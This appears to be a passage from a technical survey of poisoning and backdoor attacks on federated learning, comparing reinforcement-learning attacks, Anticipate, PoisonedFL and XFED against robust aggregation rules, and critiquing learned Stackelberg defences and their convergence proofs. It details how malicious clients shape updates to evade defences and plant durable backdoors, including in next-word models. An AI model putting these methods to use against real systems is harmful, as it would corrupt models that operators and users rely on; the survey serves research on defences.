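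Sampling fewer sets also gives the penalty more weight. The loss adds up the rewards of all the sets but includes the penalty only once, so halving the number of sets shifts the balance between rewards and penalty as much as doubling λ does. With 25 sets instead of 50, backdoor accuracy fell from 90.55 to 46.90 per cent, close to the result at λ = 20. With ten sets it fell to 31.94 per cent. Yu and colleagues attribute this to noisier estimates of which layers help. Noise must play some part, because the client poisoned six layers with 25 sets and seven with ten, whereas a heavier penalty should have reduced the number.

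This sensitivity weakens the claim that the attacker need not know the defence. Yu and colleagues could try four penalties against RLR and keep the best. A real attacker cannot rerun the server's training, so they would have to simulate the server to tune λ in advance.

### Practising against several aggregation rules

*A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an untargeted attack in which the attacker prepares for more than one defence. As in the attack by Li and colleagues, the malicious clients infer what data the other clients hold, build a simulator and train a policy in it. The clients use the global gradient to train a conditional generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images of any requested class. The trained network can supply as many simulated examples as the attacker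 wants, whereas gradient inversion reconstructs them batch by batch.

The policy sets a scaling coefficient and a noise value for each layer. If gₗ is the gradient for layer l, the malicious version has the form

uₗ = cₗ · gₗ + noiseₗ,

so a negative cₗ pushes that layer away from what honest training would do, while other layers can stay close to normal. For a network with 20 layers, this means 40 numbers per round, compared with two or three in Li and colleagues' attack. The policy can therefore treat layers differently, but apart from the noise, each layer still moves along the honest gradient or directly against it.

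The new element is meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on a family of related tasks so that it can adapt to another after a little practice. For this attack, each aggregation rule is a task. Let Jᵢ(θ) be the expected reward against rule i of a policy with parameters θ. In one common form of the method, the agent looks for the θ that maximises

Σᵢ Jᵢ(θ + α∇Jᵢ(θ)).

The agent learns θ in advance and adapts it with the term α∇Jᵢ(θ), a short step in the direction that improves the policy against the aggregation rule it now faces. Suppose the best scale for an update is 1 against Krum and 9 under plain averaging. A policy that always used the midpoint, 5, might fail against Krum and would give up almost half the possible scale under averaging. A meta-trained policy only has to start from a point where a few trials show whether to raise or lower the scale.

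To adapt during a real attack, the malicious clients need some sign of whether an update worked. They can estimate the loss of each new shared model on the data they have inferred, but only in rounds when the server selects one of them. Meta-training reduces the number of trials they need, but they must still know the simulator's other inputs, such as the server's learning rate and the number of clients.

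Zhou and colleagues report that the attack lowered accuracy to around 10 per cent on three datasets under various aggregation rules, and that it generalised better than earlier attacks. How useful this is to a black-box attacker depends on which rules the policy was trained against. If it was tested against those same rules, the result would mean that one policy can handle several known defences, which helps an attacker who has narrowed down the possibilities. An attacker facing an unfamiliar defence would need the policy to work against rules that were not used in training.

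### Choosing when to manipulate a reinforcement learner

Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, study the timing of an attack on federated reinforcement learning, where the clients are agents that jointly train a policy. Their attacker chooses moments within its own practice runs rather than choosing rounds directly, and it sends a manipulated update in any round where at least one moment qualifies. A fixed threshold, rather than a learned rule, determines which moments qualify.

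In each round, a malicious client lets the current policy act in its own copy of the task. In every state along the way, the policy assigns a probability p(a) to each available action a. The client computes the normalised entropy,

h = −Σₐ p(a) log p(a) / log(number of actions),

which is 1 if all actions are equally likely and 0 if the policy is certain. It selects the states where h exceeds 0.9. With four actions, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give h = 0.92, so the client selects the state. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.68, and it leaves the state alone.

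In an uncertain state, a small change to the network's parameters can change which action the policy takes. Zheng and Chen prove that with two actions, entropy ranks states in the same order as their average sensitivity to small random parameter changes. The proof assumes the network's outputs respond to its parameters equally strongly in every state. Under this assumption, sensitivity is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of one action, so it peaks at q = 0.5, as entropy does. With more actions, the two orders can differ. For example, probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05 have a higher entropy than 0.40, 0.40, 0.19 and 0.01, but a lower sensitivity.

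After selecting the states, the client computes its honest update and adds a step that makes one fixed action more likely in those states. It rescales the sum to the length of the honest update, then keeps each parameter's change within 0.85 standard deviations of the running average of its own earlier honest updates. The client needs no information about other clients or the server's defence.

The main test was LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing in which a score of 200 counts as success. The 30 clients, ten of them malicious, were split into five groups. Each group trained its own policy, and the policies voted on every action. Fang, Wang and Gong had proposed this arrangement as a defence. Within each group, the server discarded updates that were too far from a robust reference. The table shows how many points the attack lowered the score by in three runs when the client selected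 states in different ways.

| States selected | Share of states | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy above 0.9 | 5.7% | 148.2 | 137.5 | 370.6 | 218.8 |
| Random | 7.2% | 197.9 | 59.3 | 90.6 | 115.9 |
| Random | 15% | −15.9 | 50.0 | 273.8 | 102.6 |
| All | 100% | −4.3 | 36.7 | 49.8 | 27.4 |

In all three runs, selecting states by entropy did more damage than manipulating every state. Its advantage over random selection is less certain. Random selection did more damage in the first run, but Zheng and Chen also report that another random selection of 5.7 per cent of states in that run caused a loss of only 92.0 points. Because two similar random selections differed by more than 100 points, three runs are too few to measure the benefit of using entropy.

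Because the client rescales its update, the server receives a malicious update of normal length whether the client selected 5 per cent of the states or all of them. The voting defence had little chance to help, since each group of six clients included two malicious ones and no group trained a clean policy. In the third run, the share of decisions in which the two most popular actions tied rose from 7.9 to 38.0 per cent. During one descent, the vote tied between firing the main engine and doing nothing. The craft did nothing, and later tipped over and crashed.

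The attack failed when the server simply averaged all 30 clients' updates, and the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the clean one. On a pole-balancing task with two actions, pushes towards opposite actions nearly cancel in uncertain states. The attack lowered the score by an average of 55 points out of 500 when malicious groups alternated between the two actions, and by 111 when they all pushed towards the same one. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the threshold either failed to separate states or selected nearly all of them. The method has no direct equivalent for image classifiers, whose clients train on a fixed set of examples rather than passing through a sequence of states.

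Because the malicious clients keep pushing towards the same action, their updates resemble one another from round to round. Zheng and Chen tried a defence that accumulates evidence against each client. It caught about 98 per cent of malicious updates and reduced the median loss to 38 points. But it rejected between 23 and 32 per cent of honest updates, and the loss still reached 82 points in one run.

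## Long-horizon attacks without reinforcement learning

An attacker can look beyond the current round without reinforcement learning. It can simulate the next few rounds and calculate which update works best over them, or follow a fixed rule that makes the damage add up over many rounds. If these attacks do as well as the learned ones, much of the gain credited to reinforcement learning comes from the longer horizon.

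### Optimising a backdoor through simulated rounds

*Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) describes Anticipate, a backdoor attack by a single malicious client on a server that clips and averages updates. The client looks for the malicious model that will work best over the next k rounds.

1. It simulates the current round by averaging x with the models of some simulated honest clients, which gives w₁.
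2. It simulates k − 1 further rounds with honest clients only, which gives w₂ to wₖ.
3. It adds up the loss on triggered data and the loss on clean data for all the models from w₁ to wₖ.
4. It computes how this sum changes with x by backpropagating through all the simulated rounds, adjusts x, and starts again with fresh random data.

The simulated clients train on the attacker's own data. The attacker simulates only some of the clients in each round because every simulated training step uses memory. Five rounds with ten simulated clients fit in 11 gigabytes of graphics card memory.

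The number of simulated rounds can change which update looks best. Suppose a backdoor has strength 2a + b, where a and b are parameters, and the attacker can raise one of them by 1. Honest training halves a every round but removes only a tenth of b. Over five rounds, raising a adds 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the strength, and raising b adds 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. Raising a therefore gives the higher total over three rounds (3.5 against 2.71), but raising b gives the higher total over five (4.10 against 3.88).

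In the main experiments, the malicious client took part in 50 or 100 randomly chosen rounds among the first 500, and training continued to round 2,000. On CIFAR-10, with data that differed between clients, Anticipate's backdoor accuracy averaged 73.8 per cent after the last attack, compared with 47.6 per cent for a greedy version that ignored later rounds. The figures were 31.3 and 11.0 per cent on next-word prediction, and 29.9 and 26.9 per cent on tweet sentiment. When the client attacked in consecutive rounds, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank to about four points, because training by honest clients had little chance to erase the backdoor between attacks.

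This comparison isolates the effect of planning better than any published test of the learned attacks, because the two versions differed mainly in their horizon and the server clipped their updates to the same length. Wen and colleagues also varied the horizon from 3 to 11 rounds. Longer horizons planted the backdoor faster, but nine rounds gave the highest accuracy at the end of training. A variant that counted only the last simulated round produced the most durable backdoor but took longer to plant it.

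The simulation was good enough for a strong attack even when the attacker had only 100 images, compared with 500 for each honest client, but not when random noise replaced the simulated clients' images. The attack weakened as clients' data differed more, and it needed more attack rounds with more than 20 clients per round. Neurotoxin also made the greedy attack's backdoor last longer, but it planted the backdoor slowly and did worse than Anticipate overall.

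### Why Anticipate fails under Krum and the median

Wen and colleagues found that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median all stopped Anticipate. The trimmed mean did not stop it, but the backdoor faded sooner. They had not designed the attack for these rules, and chose clipping because industrial systems use it. They also point out that the three rules that stopped the attack noticeably lowered main-task accuracy.

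Anticipate's simulation assumes that the server uses plain averaging. If the server takes the median instead, the attacker optimises x for the wrong next model. For example, suppose nine honest clients propose to change a parameter by −0.04, −0.03 and so on up to 0.04, and the malicious client proposes 0.5. The average change is 0.05, but the median is only 0.005.

Replacing the average with the median in the simulation would not fully solve the problem. If the attacker sends 0.6 instead of 0.5, the median is still 0.005, so the derivative that guides the search is zero. Krum causes the same difficulty, because a small change to a rejected update leaves it rejected and the next model unchanged. Reinforcement learning avoids it, as it does with pruning, because it uses only the value of the reward, not its derivative.

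### Cancellation between rounds

For untargeted attacks, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, propose a simpler approach, PoisonedFL. To explain why one-round attacks weaken, they measured the flipping rate, the share of parameters that a malicious update pushes in the opposite direction from the round before. On MNIST with the trimmed mean, LMP's flipping rate was about 10 per cent for nearly 1,000 rounds, and the model's error was high. The rate then climbed above 40 per cent, and the model recovered. In MPAF, an attack in which fake clients pull the model towards a random one, the rate never fell below 35 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that random signs would give.

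Suppose the defence lets an attacker shift a parameter by 0.05 per round. Over six rounds with the signs +, +, −, −, −, +, the shifts sum to zero, whereas six shifts in one direction sum to 0.30. Over 100 rounds, shifts in a constant direction move the parameter by 5. If the sign instead has a 40 per cent chance of flipping each round, the parameter typically ends about 0.6 from its starting point.

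Honest training reduces both effects. If it removes a tenth of the error each round, the error under a constant push levels off at 0.5, as in the earlier example, while pushes that flip direction 40 per cent of the time typically leave it at around 0.14.

The flipping rate alone does not prove that cancellation caused the recovery, because the recovery may have caused some of the flipping. LMP always pushes against the current direction of honest training, and that direction fluctuates once the model is close to convergence.

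### One direction and an adjustable length

Before the attack, the PoisonedFL attacker chooses +1 or −1 for each parameter with equal probability, giving a vector s that does not depend on the data or the task. All fake clients then push every parameter in the direction given by s for the rest of training. Xie, Fang and Gong rely on the fact that a neural network moved far enough in a random direction ends up making roughly random predictions. In tests on CIFAR-10 with six random vectors, the error was between 81 and 90 per cent.

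The attacker adjusts only the sizes of the changes. In round t every fake client sends

λ · v ⊙ s,

where v is a vector of non-negative numbers with length 1, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and λ sets the overall length. To choose v, the attacker takes the last change in the global model, subtracts the last malicious update scaled to the same length, and uses the absolute values of what is left. This roughly estimates how much honest clients change each parameter, so the fake updates are large where honest ones are large.

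The length follows the server's last step:

λ = c · ‖wₜ − wₜ₋₁‖,

with c = 8 at the start. The attacker lowers c if the attack seems to be failing, and judges this from the global models alone. It looks at the total change in the model over the past 50 rounds and counts the parameters that moved in the direction given by s. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, each parameter would match s with probability one half, because the attacker chose s by coin toss. If the count is so high that chance would produce it at most once in 100 times, the attacker leaves c alone. Otherwise it multiplies c by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

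For a model with a million parameters, about 501,200 matches (50.12 per cent) are enough to pass. The test therefore detects even a slight influence on the model, so the attacker may keep c at 8 when a smaller value would get more updates accepted. The attacker also can't correct a reduction that went too far, because c never rises again.

### Results under eight defences

Xie, Fang and Gong simulated 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones. They report this as 20 per cent, the ratio of fake clients to honest ones, but fake clients made up 16.7 per cent of the total. The server drew a tenth of all clients each round, so about 24 of the 144 drawn were fake. Training lasted 6,000 rounds on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. The other datasets were Fashion-MNIST, FEMNIST and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes.

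The table shows the error on CIFAR-10 in per cent. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by vote, and FLDetector removes clients whose updates are inconsistent from round to round. The LMP and min-max attackers saw all honest updates, and the LMP attacker also knew the aggregation rule. The MPAF and PoisonedFL attackers had neither kind of information.

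| Defence | No attack | LMP | Min-max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 34.8 | 90.0 |
| Median | 34.5 | 52.0 | 54.6 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| Norm clipping | 35.0 | 58.0 | 62.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| FLTrust | 34.8 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 34.0 | 88.8 |
| FLAME | 37.5 | 37.9 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 80.1 |
| FLCert | 37.9 | 37.8 | 37.7 | 61.6 | 90.0 |
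| FLDetector | 34.5 | 34.5 | 90.0 | 34.5 | 90.0 |

PoisonedFL did more damage than all seven rival attacks in 32 of the 40 combinations of dataset and defence. At least one rival did more damage in two, and in the other six, PoisonedFL and at least one rival both reduced the model to random guessing. Its weakest result was on Purchase under FLAME, where the error rose only from 12 to 28 per cent. When there were only 5 per cent as many fake clients as honest ones, it still broke every defence on CIFAR-10 except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

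FLDetector failed because PoisonedFL's updates are more consistent than most. The FLTrust result is more surprising, because a random direction should have little in common with the update the server computes from its root data. Yet on Purchase, FLTrust gave fake updates slightly higher trust scores on average than honest ones.

The results also offer a rough test of the diagnosis. One rival attack, in which fake clients sent enormous random vectors, raised the error on CIFAR-10 by at most three points under the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping. Under these three rules, a version of PoisonedFL with updates of fixed, enormous length did about as well as the full attack, so a lasting direction seems to matter far more there than careful scaling. The comparison is imperfect because the random vectors probably also differed between clients within a round. Under Multi-Krum and FLDetector,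 which discard whole updates, the attacker had to adjust the length.

The norm-clipping test was easier for the attack than it sounds, because the server set the clipping threshold in each round to the average length of the honest updates. Honest clients are likely to send longer updates once the model is badly wrong, so the threshold would have risen as the damage grew.

Xie, Fang and Gong also tested defences designed to stop their own attack. A server can flag clients whose updates hardly ever change sign, but this stopped working once the fake clients flipped about 8 per cent of their signs at random and gave those parameters tiny values. A server can also flag clients that send nearly identical updates, but the attackers avoided this by adding noise. With both changes, the attack still reduced the model to nearly random guessing. Shrinking the model's total change to a fixed length lowered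 the error somewhat, but the error stayed high because the model had still moved in the attacker's direction.

### Attackers who do not communicate

PoisonedFL depends on one person controlling many fake clients, and a server that verifies its clients might detect the fake ones. In XFED, Mouri and colleagues instead consider malware that infects ordinary phones. Each phone attacks alone and cannot exchange data or agree on a common update with the others. It has access to its own data and the global models the server sends out.

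An infected client first computes its honest update g and then sends

g − μ · g/‖g‖.

If the client's honest update g has length 2 and μ is 5, the client sends −1.5g, which is g reversed and lengthened by half. The client calculates μ from the last eight changes in the global model. For each parameter, it adds the median change to four times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds hardly affect. The length of the resulting vector is μ.

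XFED uses past rounds only to set the size of its malicious update. It takes the direction from the current honest update, so the direction can reverse from one round to the next, which PoisonedFL is meant to avoid. Mouri and colleagues tested both attacks with 20 per cent of clients malicious, and the next table shows the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points.

| Defence | PoisonedFL, original test | PoisonedFL, Mouri and colleagues | XFED |
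|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 |

PoisonedFL did far worse in the second test than in the first. Mouri and colleagues say that it is sensitive to its settings and works poorly when a small group of clients all take part in every round. The length of training probably matters too. Mouri and colleagues trained for 275 rounds, compared with 6,000 in the original test, which gave the attack's damage much less time to accumulate.

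A second test partly supports this. It used Purchase with 10,000 clients, drawing 1 per cent of them per round for 500 rounds. PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 41 to 62 points under Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, about the same range as in the original experiments. Under FLTrust it lowered accuracy by less than four points, compared with 46 originally. Neither test reproduced PoisonedFL's success against FLTrust.

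XFED did most of its damage under defences that look for outlying updates, such as FLAME, because its updates stay within the normal range of variation. Rules that treat each parameter separately cut off part of every malicious update and limited the loss on MNIST to about 15 points. XFED's success under FLAME shows that an attacker can ruin a model without pushing it in the same direction every round.

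FLTrust was the most effective defence. On the Purchase dataset, XFED reduced its accuracy by 8.8 points when the root data was balanced and by 14.8 points when 70 per cent of the root data came from one class. This imbalance also lowered accuracy without an attack from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent. Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust wherever a server can collect root data.

Their setup assumes that the server sends every new model to all clients. If it sent each model only to the clients selected for that round, a phone selected in 1 per cent of rounds would receive about five models in 500 rounds, usually many rounds apart. It could not measure the change from one round to the next unless the infected phones shared the models they received.

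### Two further approaches

*AMA* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the malicious client's own data. The client searches for the change to its local model's parameters that most misleads the model's predictions, then sends that change as its update. Li and colleagues' learned attack includes a similar search for a bad model, but a trained policy controls how far the search goes. Wu and colleagues report that AMA did more damage than the best earlier attacks under plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and FoundationFL. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) introduced FoundationFL, in which the server adds synthetic updates to the clients' updates and then applies an existing rule such as the median. AMA's basic idea does not involve later rounds, so its results are evidence for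 a better search within a round.

*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan et al., 2025) uses sliding mode control, an engineering method that keeps a system on a chosen path by correcting deviations. The attacker picks a final accuracy and steers the model towards it slowly enough to avoid notice. The attacker pursues this long-horizon goal by continual correction instead of using a policy trained in advance.

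### Compared with the learned attacks

The attacks make very different demands on the attacker.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Main computation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attack on accuracy | Aggregation rule, server settings, own data | Hours of policy training in a simulator |
| Anticipate | Clients' training settings, own data | Backpropagation through several simulated rounds for each update |
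| PoisonedFL | Successive global models | Simple arithmetic on the parameters |
| XFED | Successive global models, own data | One honest training run per update |
| AMA | Own data | A search for a harmful change to the local model |

Only one published experiment appears to compare a learned attack directly with any of the attacks in this section. In that experiment, a durability test by Li and colleagues, the learned backdoor lasted longer than Anticipate's. But the server did not clip updates, and Wen and colleagues designed Anticipate for a server that does, so repeating the test with clipping would be more informative.

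No study seems to have directly compared these attacks with learned ones when the goal is to reduce overall accuracy. Xie, Fang and Gong tested seven rival attacks and Mouri and colleagues tested six, but none were trained by reinforcement learning. The published results can't be compared across papers either, because the learned attack had 1,000 rounds and 20 malicious clients in 100, while PoisonedFL had at least six times as many rounds and a slightly smaller share of malicious clients. In their benchmark paper, Zhang and colleagues criticize the field in general because most researchers test their attacks in isolation and under inconsistent conditions.

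Reconstructing the clients' data evidently does little for an attacker who then optimises one round at a time, which helps to explain the learned attack's strength. Xie, Fang and Gong reconstructed images from the first 40 global models and gave them to the LMP and min-max attackers in place of real honest updates. Under median aggregation on MNIST, the error stayed between 4.7 and 4.8 per cent, the same as without an attack.

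The argument for reinforcement learning is its flexibility. An attacker can put any known defence into the simulator, including pruning or a rule that discards whole updates, and can reward any goal that can be measured there. By contrast, Anticipate needs a defence it can differentiate through. PoisonedFL is suited only to untargeted attacks, because it moves the model in a random direction, which destroys the main-task accuracy that a backdoor attacker has to preserve.

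Fixed rules have the advantage when the attacker knows little. PoisonedFL and XFED need no simulator, so they avoid the problem that made the learned backdoor attack fail against norm clipping, where the simulator contained the wrong defence. PoisonedFL also needs no data, and it can start in the first rounds instead of waiting for a policy. Nobody has yet shown that reinforcement learning is necessary for attacks on accuracy. A fair test would run PoisonedFL and a learned policy against the same server for the same number of rounds. It would also include a policy that sets only the length of updates in PoisonedFL's fixed direction, to measure what learning adds when the direction already stays the same across rounds.

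## Defences that are themselves trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker who knows that the server uses Krum or the clipped median can put that rule into a simulator and train a policy to defeat it. The server can use the same method before federated training begins, simulating attacks to learn which defence settings hold up against them. Li and colleagues do this in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, whose simulations include the learned attacks on accuracy and the learned backdoor attacks.

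### A game in which the server commits first

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) observes it and chooses the best response. The leader should therefore judge each strategy by its result after the follower responds. Suppose that under today's attack a model reaches 70 per cent accuracy with loose clipping and 55 per cent with tight clipping, but an attacker who adapts can lower these figures to 20 and 50 per cent. The server, as leader, should then choose tight clipping, even though loose clipping gives higher accuracy under today's attack.

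In Li and colleagues' game, the server is the leader and the malicious clients are jointly the follower. The state is the current global model. In each round the server chooses an aggregation rule and a post-training defence h, and the malicious clients choose their updates. The server's reward is −F(h(w)), where h(w) is the repaired model and F is its loss on clean data. The attacker's reward depends on its type, ξ, which specifies each malicious client's goal, method and settings, such as the trigger. The server does not know the type, only a list of possible types and a probability distribution Q over them, which makes the game Bayesian.

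Let θ stand for the server's policy and φ for the attacker's, and let J_D and J_A be the defender's and attacker's expected total rewards. In a Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium, the server picks the θ that maximises the average over Q of

J_D(θ, φ*, ξ), where φ* maximises J_A(θ, φ, ξ).

This policy never changes during real training, although the malicious updates reveal something about the attacker's type. Li and colleagues therefore define a meta-Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the server picks a policy that it will go on to adjust. It maximises the average of

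J_D(θ + η∇J_D(τ), φ*, ξ),

where τ is a record of training under the actual attack and η is the size of the adjustment. The attacker now responds to the adjusted policy.

A good starting policy can be very different from a good fixed one. Suppose the policy is a single number x, and two attacks are equally likely. The server's loss is x² under attack A and 4(x − 1)² under attack B. The best fixed choice is x = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. A server that can take one gradient step with step size η = 0.125 after the attack begins does better to start at x = 0. Under attack A the gradient is zero, so x stays at 0, and under attack B the step moves x to 1, so the loss is zero in both cases. Without that step, the average loss at x = 0 would be 2, compared with 0.4 at x = 0.8.

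### Training the starting policy

The server's policy, like the attacker's, cannot set millions of parameters directly. It sees the last two hidden layers of the global model and chooses three numbers per round:

- the length to which the server clips updates
- the share of values that the trimmed mean drops
- the strength of the post-training defence, either neuron clipping or pruning.

Li and colleagues show why fixed values of these numbers do badly. Under DBA on CIFAR-10, a clipping threshold of 0.2 gave 63 per cent main-task accuracy but almost 100 per cent backdoor accuracy. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 lowered backdoor accuracy only to 44 per cent and reduced main-task accuracy to 36 per cent. The strictest neuron clipping removed the backdoor but left main-task accuracy at 25 per cent.

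The server trains its policy in a simulated system of ten clients. It trains a generative model on its root images (100 for MNIST, 200 for CIFAR-10) to produce as many more images as the simulation needs. Each of the 100 training iterations has four steps.

1. The server draws ten attacks from its list.
2. For each attack, it simulates 200 rounds (500 for CIFAR-10) and adjusts a copy of its policy to that attack.
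3. The attacker trains against the adjusted copy.
4. The server works out how to improve each copy against the retrained attacker, and moves its starting policy in the average of these directions.

When real training begins, the server adapts the policy during the first 50 rounds on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. It cannot measure the true reward without access to the clients' data, so it estimates the reward from generated images and from images that it reconstructs from updates by gradient inversion. It looks for backdoors with Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern to which the model is unusually sensitive. Li and colleagues argue that this does not delay training, because a real server may wait up to ten minutes for its clients in each round.

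They call the full version meta-SG. They also tested a simpler version, meta-RL, in which the simulated attackers follow fixed methods and do not respond to the defence.

### Accuracy under familiar attacks

The most complete results are for meta-RL on CIFAR-10. Each table cell gives average main-task accuracy and then backdoor accuracy, in per cent. "Backdoor" means ordinary backdoor training.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | Clipped median | FLTrust and neuron clipping | Meta-RL |
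|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 / 10.0 | 71.4 / 10.7 | 52.8 / 12.1 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 |
| IPM | 13.7 / 3.1 | 68.3 / 10.5 | 51.7 / 12.2 | 66.6 / 9.7 | 68.6 / 6.4 |
| LMP | 11.2 / 11.7 | 70.7 / 9.9 | 51.4 / 12.1 | 70.8 / 10.4 | 71.1 / 3.7 |
| Backdoor | 71.4 / 100 | 71.5 / 100 | 52.0 / 53.4 | 71.0 / 10.6 | 71.1 / 1.4 |
| DBA | 70.1 / 78.2 | 70.1 / 80.5 | 49.4 / 62.6 | 66.2 / 99.5 | 67.0 / 28.4 |
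| IPM and backdoor | 31.0 / 82.2 | 69.1 / 100 | 51.0 / 57.8 | 68.2 / 2.7 | 69.5 / 0.3 |
| LMP and DBA | 11.2 / 18.2 | 70.1 / 76.2 | 48.4 / 63.4 | 60.3 / 84.2 | 69.3 / 21.4 |

The learned defence beat FLTrust by less than half a point against the two untargeted attacks. It helped most against DBA, alone or combined with LMP, where it cut backdoor accuracy to between 21 and 28 per cent. Every other defence that preserved main-task accuracy left backdoor accuracy above 70 per cent.

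These conditions favoured meta-RL, because it had trained against all four attacks in the table. The baseline that combines FLTrust with neuron clipping has the same figures, to four digits, with no attack and under ordinary backdoor training, which suggests a copying error. The number of malicious clients is also unclear, because the paper gives the default for untargeted attacks as 10 in one place and 20 in another.

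### Unseen attacks and unknown triggers

Training against attackers that respond to the defence clearly helped against learned attacks. Meta-RL, which had not been trained on such attacks, adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10, whereas Meta-SG adapted quickly on both. In their 2023 technical report on the method, Li and colleagues reported that Meta-SG reached about 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 70 per cent on CIFAR-10, close to the level without an attack. Meta-SG also handled LMP, which it had not trained on, and did only slightly worse than a version that had.

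Li and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST against two further unseen attacks. Accuracy was 86.9 per cent under an adaptive form of LMP and 87.2 per cent under a learned attack that could set only one number, compared with 86.5 per cent under the three-number attack used in training. The one-number attack is a restricted version of the training attack, so its result is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against unfamiliar attacks.

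Backdoors were harder to stop. On MNIST, the learned backdoor attack reached 99 per cent backdoor accuracy under Krum and 21 per cent under meta-SG. On CIFAR-10, meta-SG removed the backdoor when the server knew the trigger and the target label and had trained on the clients' true data, which no real server could do. When the server did not know the target label, results were unstable because the policy sometimes defended the wrong label. When it did not know the trigger, backdoor accuracy reached nearly 50 per cent by the end of training. Gradient inversion and Neural Cleanse improved both results, so protection against unknown backdoors depends on the server reconstructing its clients' data.

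### Removing pre-training or adaptation

The defence needed both pre-training and adaptation. Under IPM on MNIST, the full defence reached 89.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.3 per cent for the pre-trained policy without adaptation and 41.3 per cent for adaptation from a random starting policy. On CIFAR-10, the pre-trained policy alone reached 12.8 per cent, barely better than guessing, and adaptation alone reached 37.6 per cent. The trimmed mean, which needs no training, reached 65.4 per cent under the same attack.

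Li and colleagues attribute the policy's failure without adaptation to differences between the simulated and real systems. Another possible reason is that their equilibrium selects a policy for its value after adaptation, and such a policy can perform badly before it. In either case, the server depends on the first 50 or 100 rounds to make its policy usable. An attacker who behaved honestly during those rounds would leave the server with a policy that was not adapted to any attack. The simulated attackers never learn to do this because they train against a copy of the policy that the server has already adapted, so they cannot influence the adaptation.

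### The convergence theorem

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs on the order of ε⁻² iterations, with on the order of ε⁻⁴ samples in each, to come within ε of a first-order equilibrium. There, neither side can improve its expected reward at a rate of more than ε by slightly changing its policy. Each sample is a whole simulated training run, so halving ε takes four times as many iterations and sixteen times as many runs in each, or 64 times as many runs in total. The proof covers a version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, but the experiments used Reptile, which leaves them out to save computation.

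The theorem assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Formally, there must be constants c < 0 and d such that

r_D = c · r_A + d

for every attack type, state and pair of actions. An untargeted attack fits this exactly, with c = −1 and d = 0, because the attacker wants to raise the same loss that the server wants to lower.

A backdoor attack does not fit, because the attacker and the server both want a model that works. In the technical report, Li and colleagues have the backdoor attacker minimise the usual weighted sum of clean and backdoor loss. With equal weights, a model with a clean loss of 0.5 and a backdoor loss of 0.2 gives the attacker a weighted loss of 0.35, while a model with 1.0 for both gives 1.0. The attacker therefore prefers the first model, and so does the server, because its clean loss is lower. No negative c can describe this shared preference.

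*Meta Stackelberg Game* leaves the clean loss out of the backdoor attacker's goal, but the assumption still fails. Two models can have the same clean loss and different backdoor losses, in which case the server's reward is the same for both but the attacker's is not. The example also shows that the server's stated reward lacks a penalty for backdoors. The server must have used some such penalty in the experiments, since it simulated triggers to estimate its reward.

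*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) uses a defence that gives suspicious clients less weight, and makes the game zero-sum by defining the server's reward as the negative of the attacker's. With the objective in the technical report, however, defining the reward this way would reward the server for a high loss on clean data.

One step of the proof relies on the assumption that the game is strictly competitive. When the server changes its policy, the attacker's best response also changes, and the server generally has to account for this. In a strictly competitive game, the server can ignore the shift because a small change in the attacker's policy at its best response affects neither side's reward. The server cannot ignore it for backdoors and mixed attacks. The experiments suggest that the algorithm may still find good defences in these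 cases, but the theorem does not explain why.

Even for untargeted attacks, the assumptions are too strong as printed. One of them, a form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, implies that any attack policy where the gradient is zero is the best possible for both the attacker and the server. If one side's gain is the other's loss, this can hold only when the attacker's policy makes no difference. The condition was probably meant to refer to the server's worst case, which would remove the conflict, but the proof uses the printed form and would need correcting.

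Another result bounds how much worse the defence can do against an unseen attack. The bound grows with the distance between the training runs under the unseen attack and those under known attacks. With γ = 0.99 and 200 rounds, it can reach about 87 times the largest single-round reward, which is the maximum total discounted reward for the whole run. The bound is therefore informative only if the new attack closely resembles a known one.

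### Judging clients by their reconstructed data

Wang and colleagues, whose tests of the learned attack on accuracy appeared earlier, designed AdaAggRL, a defence that sets aggregation weights using how consistent the images reconstructed from a client's updates are from one round to the next. An honest client trains on the same data throughout, so these images should look similar, whereas those reconstructed from a malicious client's crafted updates vary erratically because the updates do not come from honest training.

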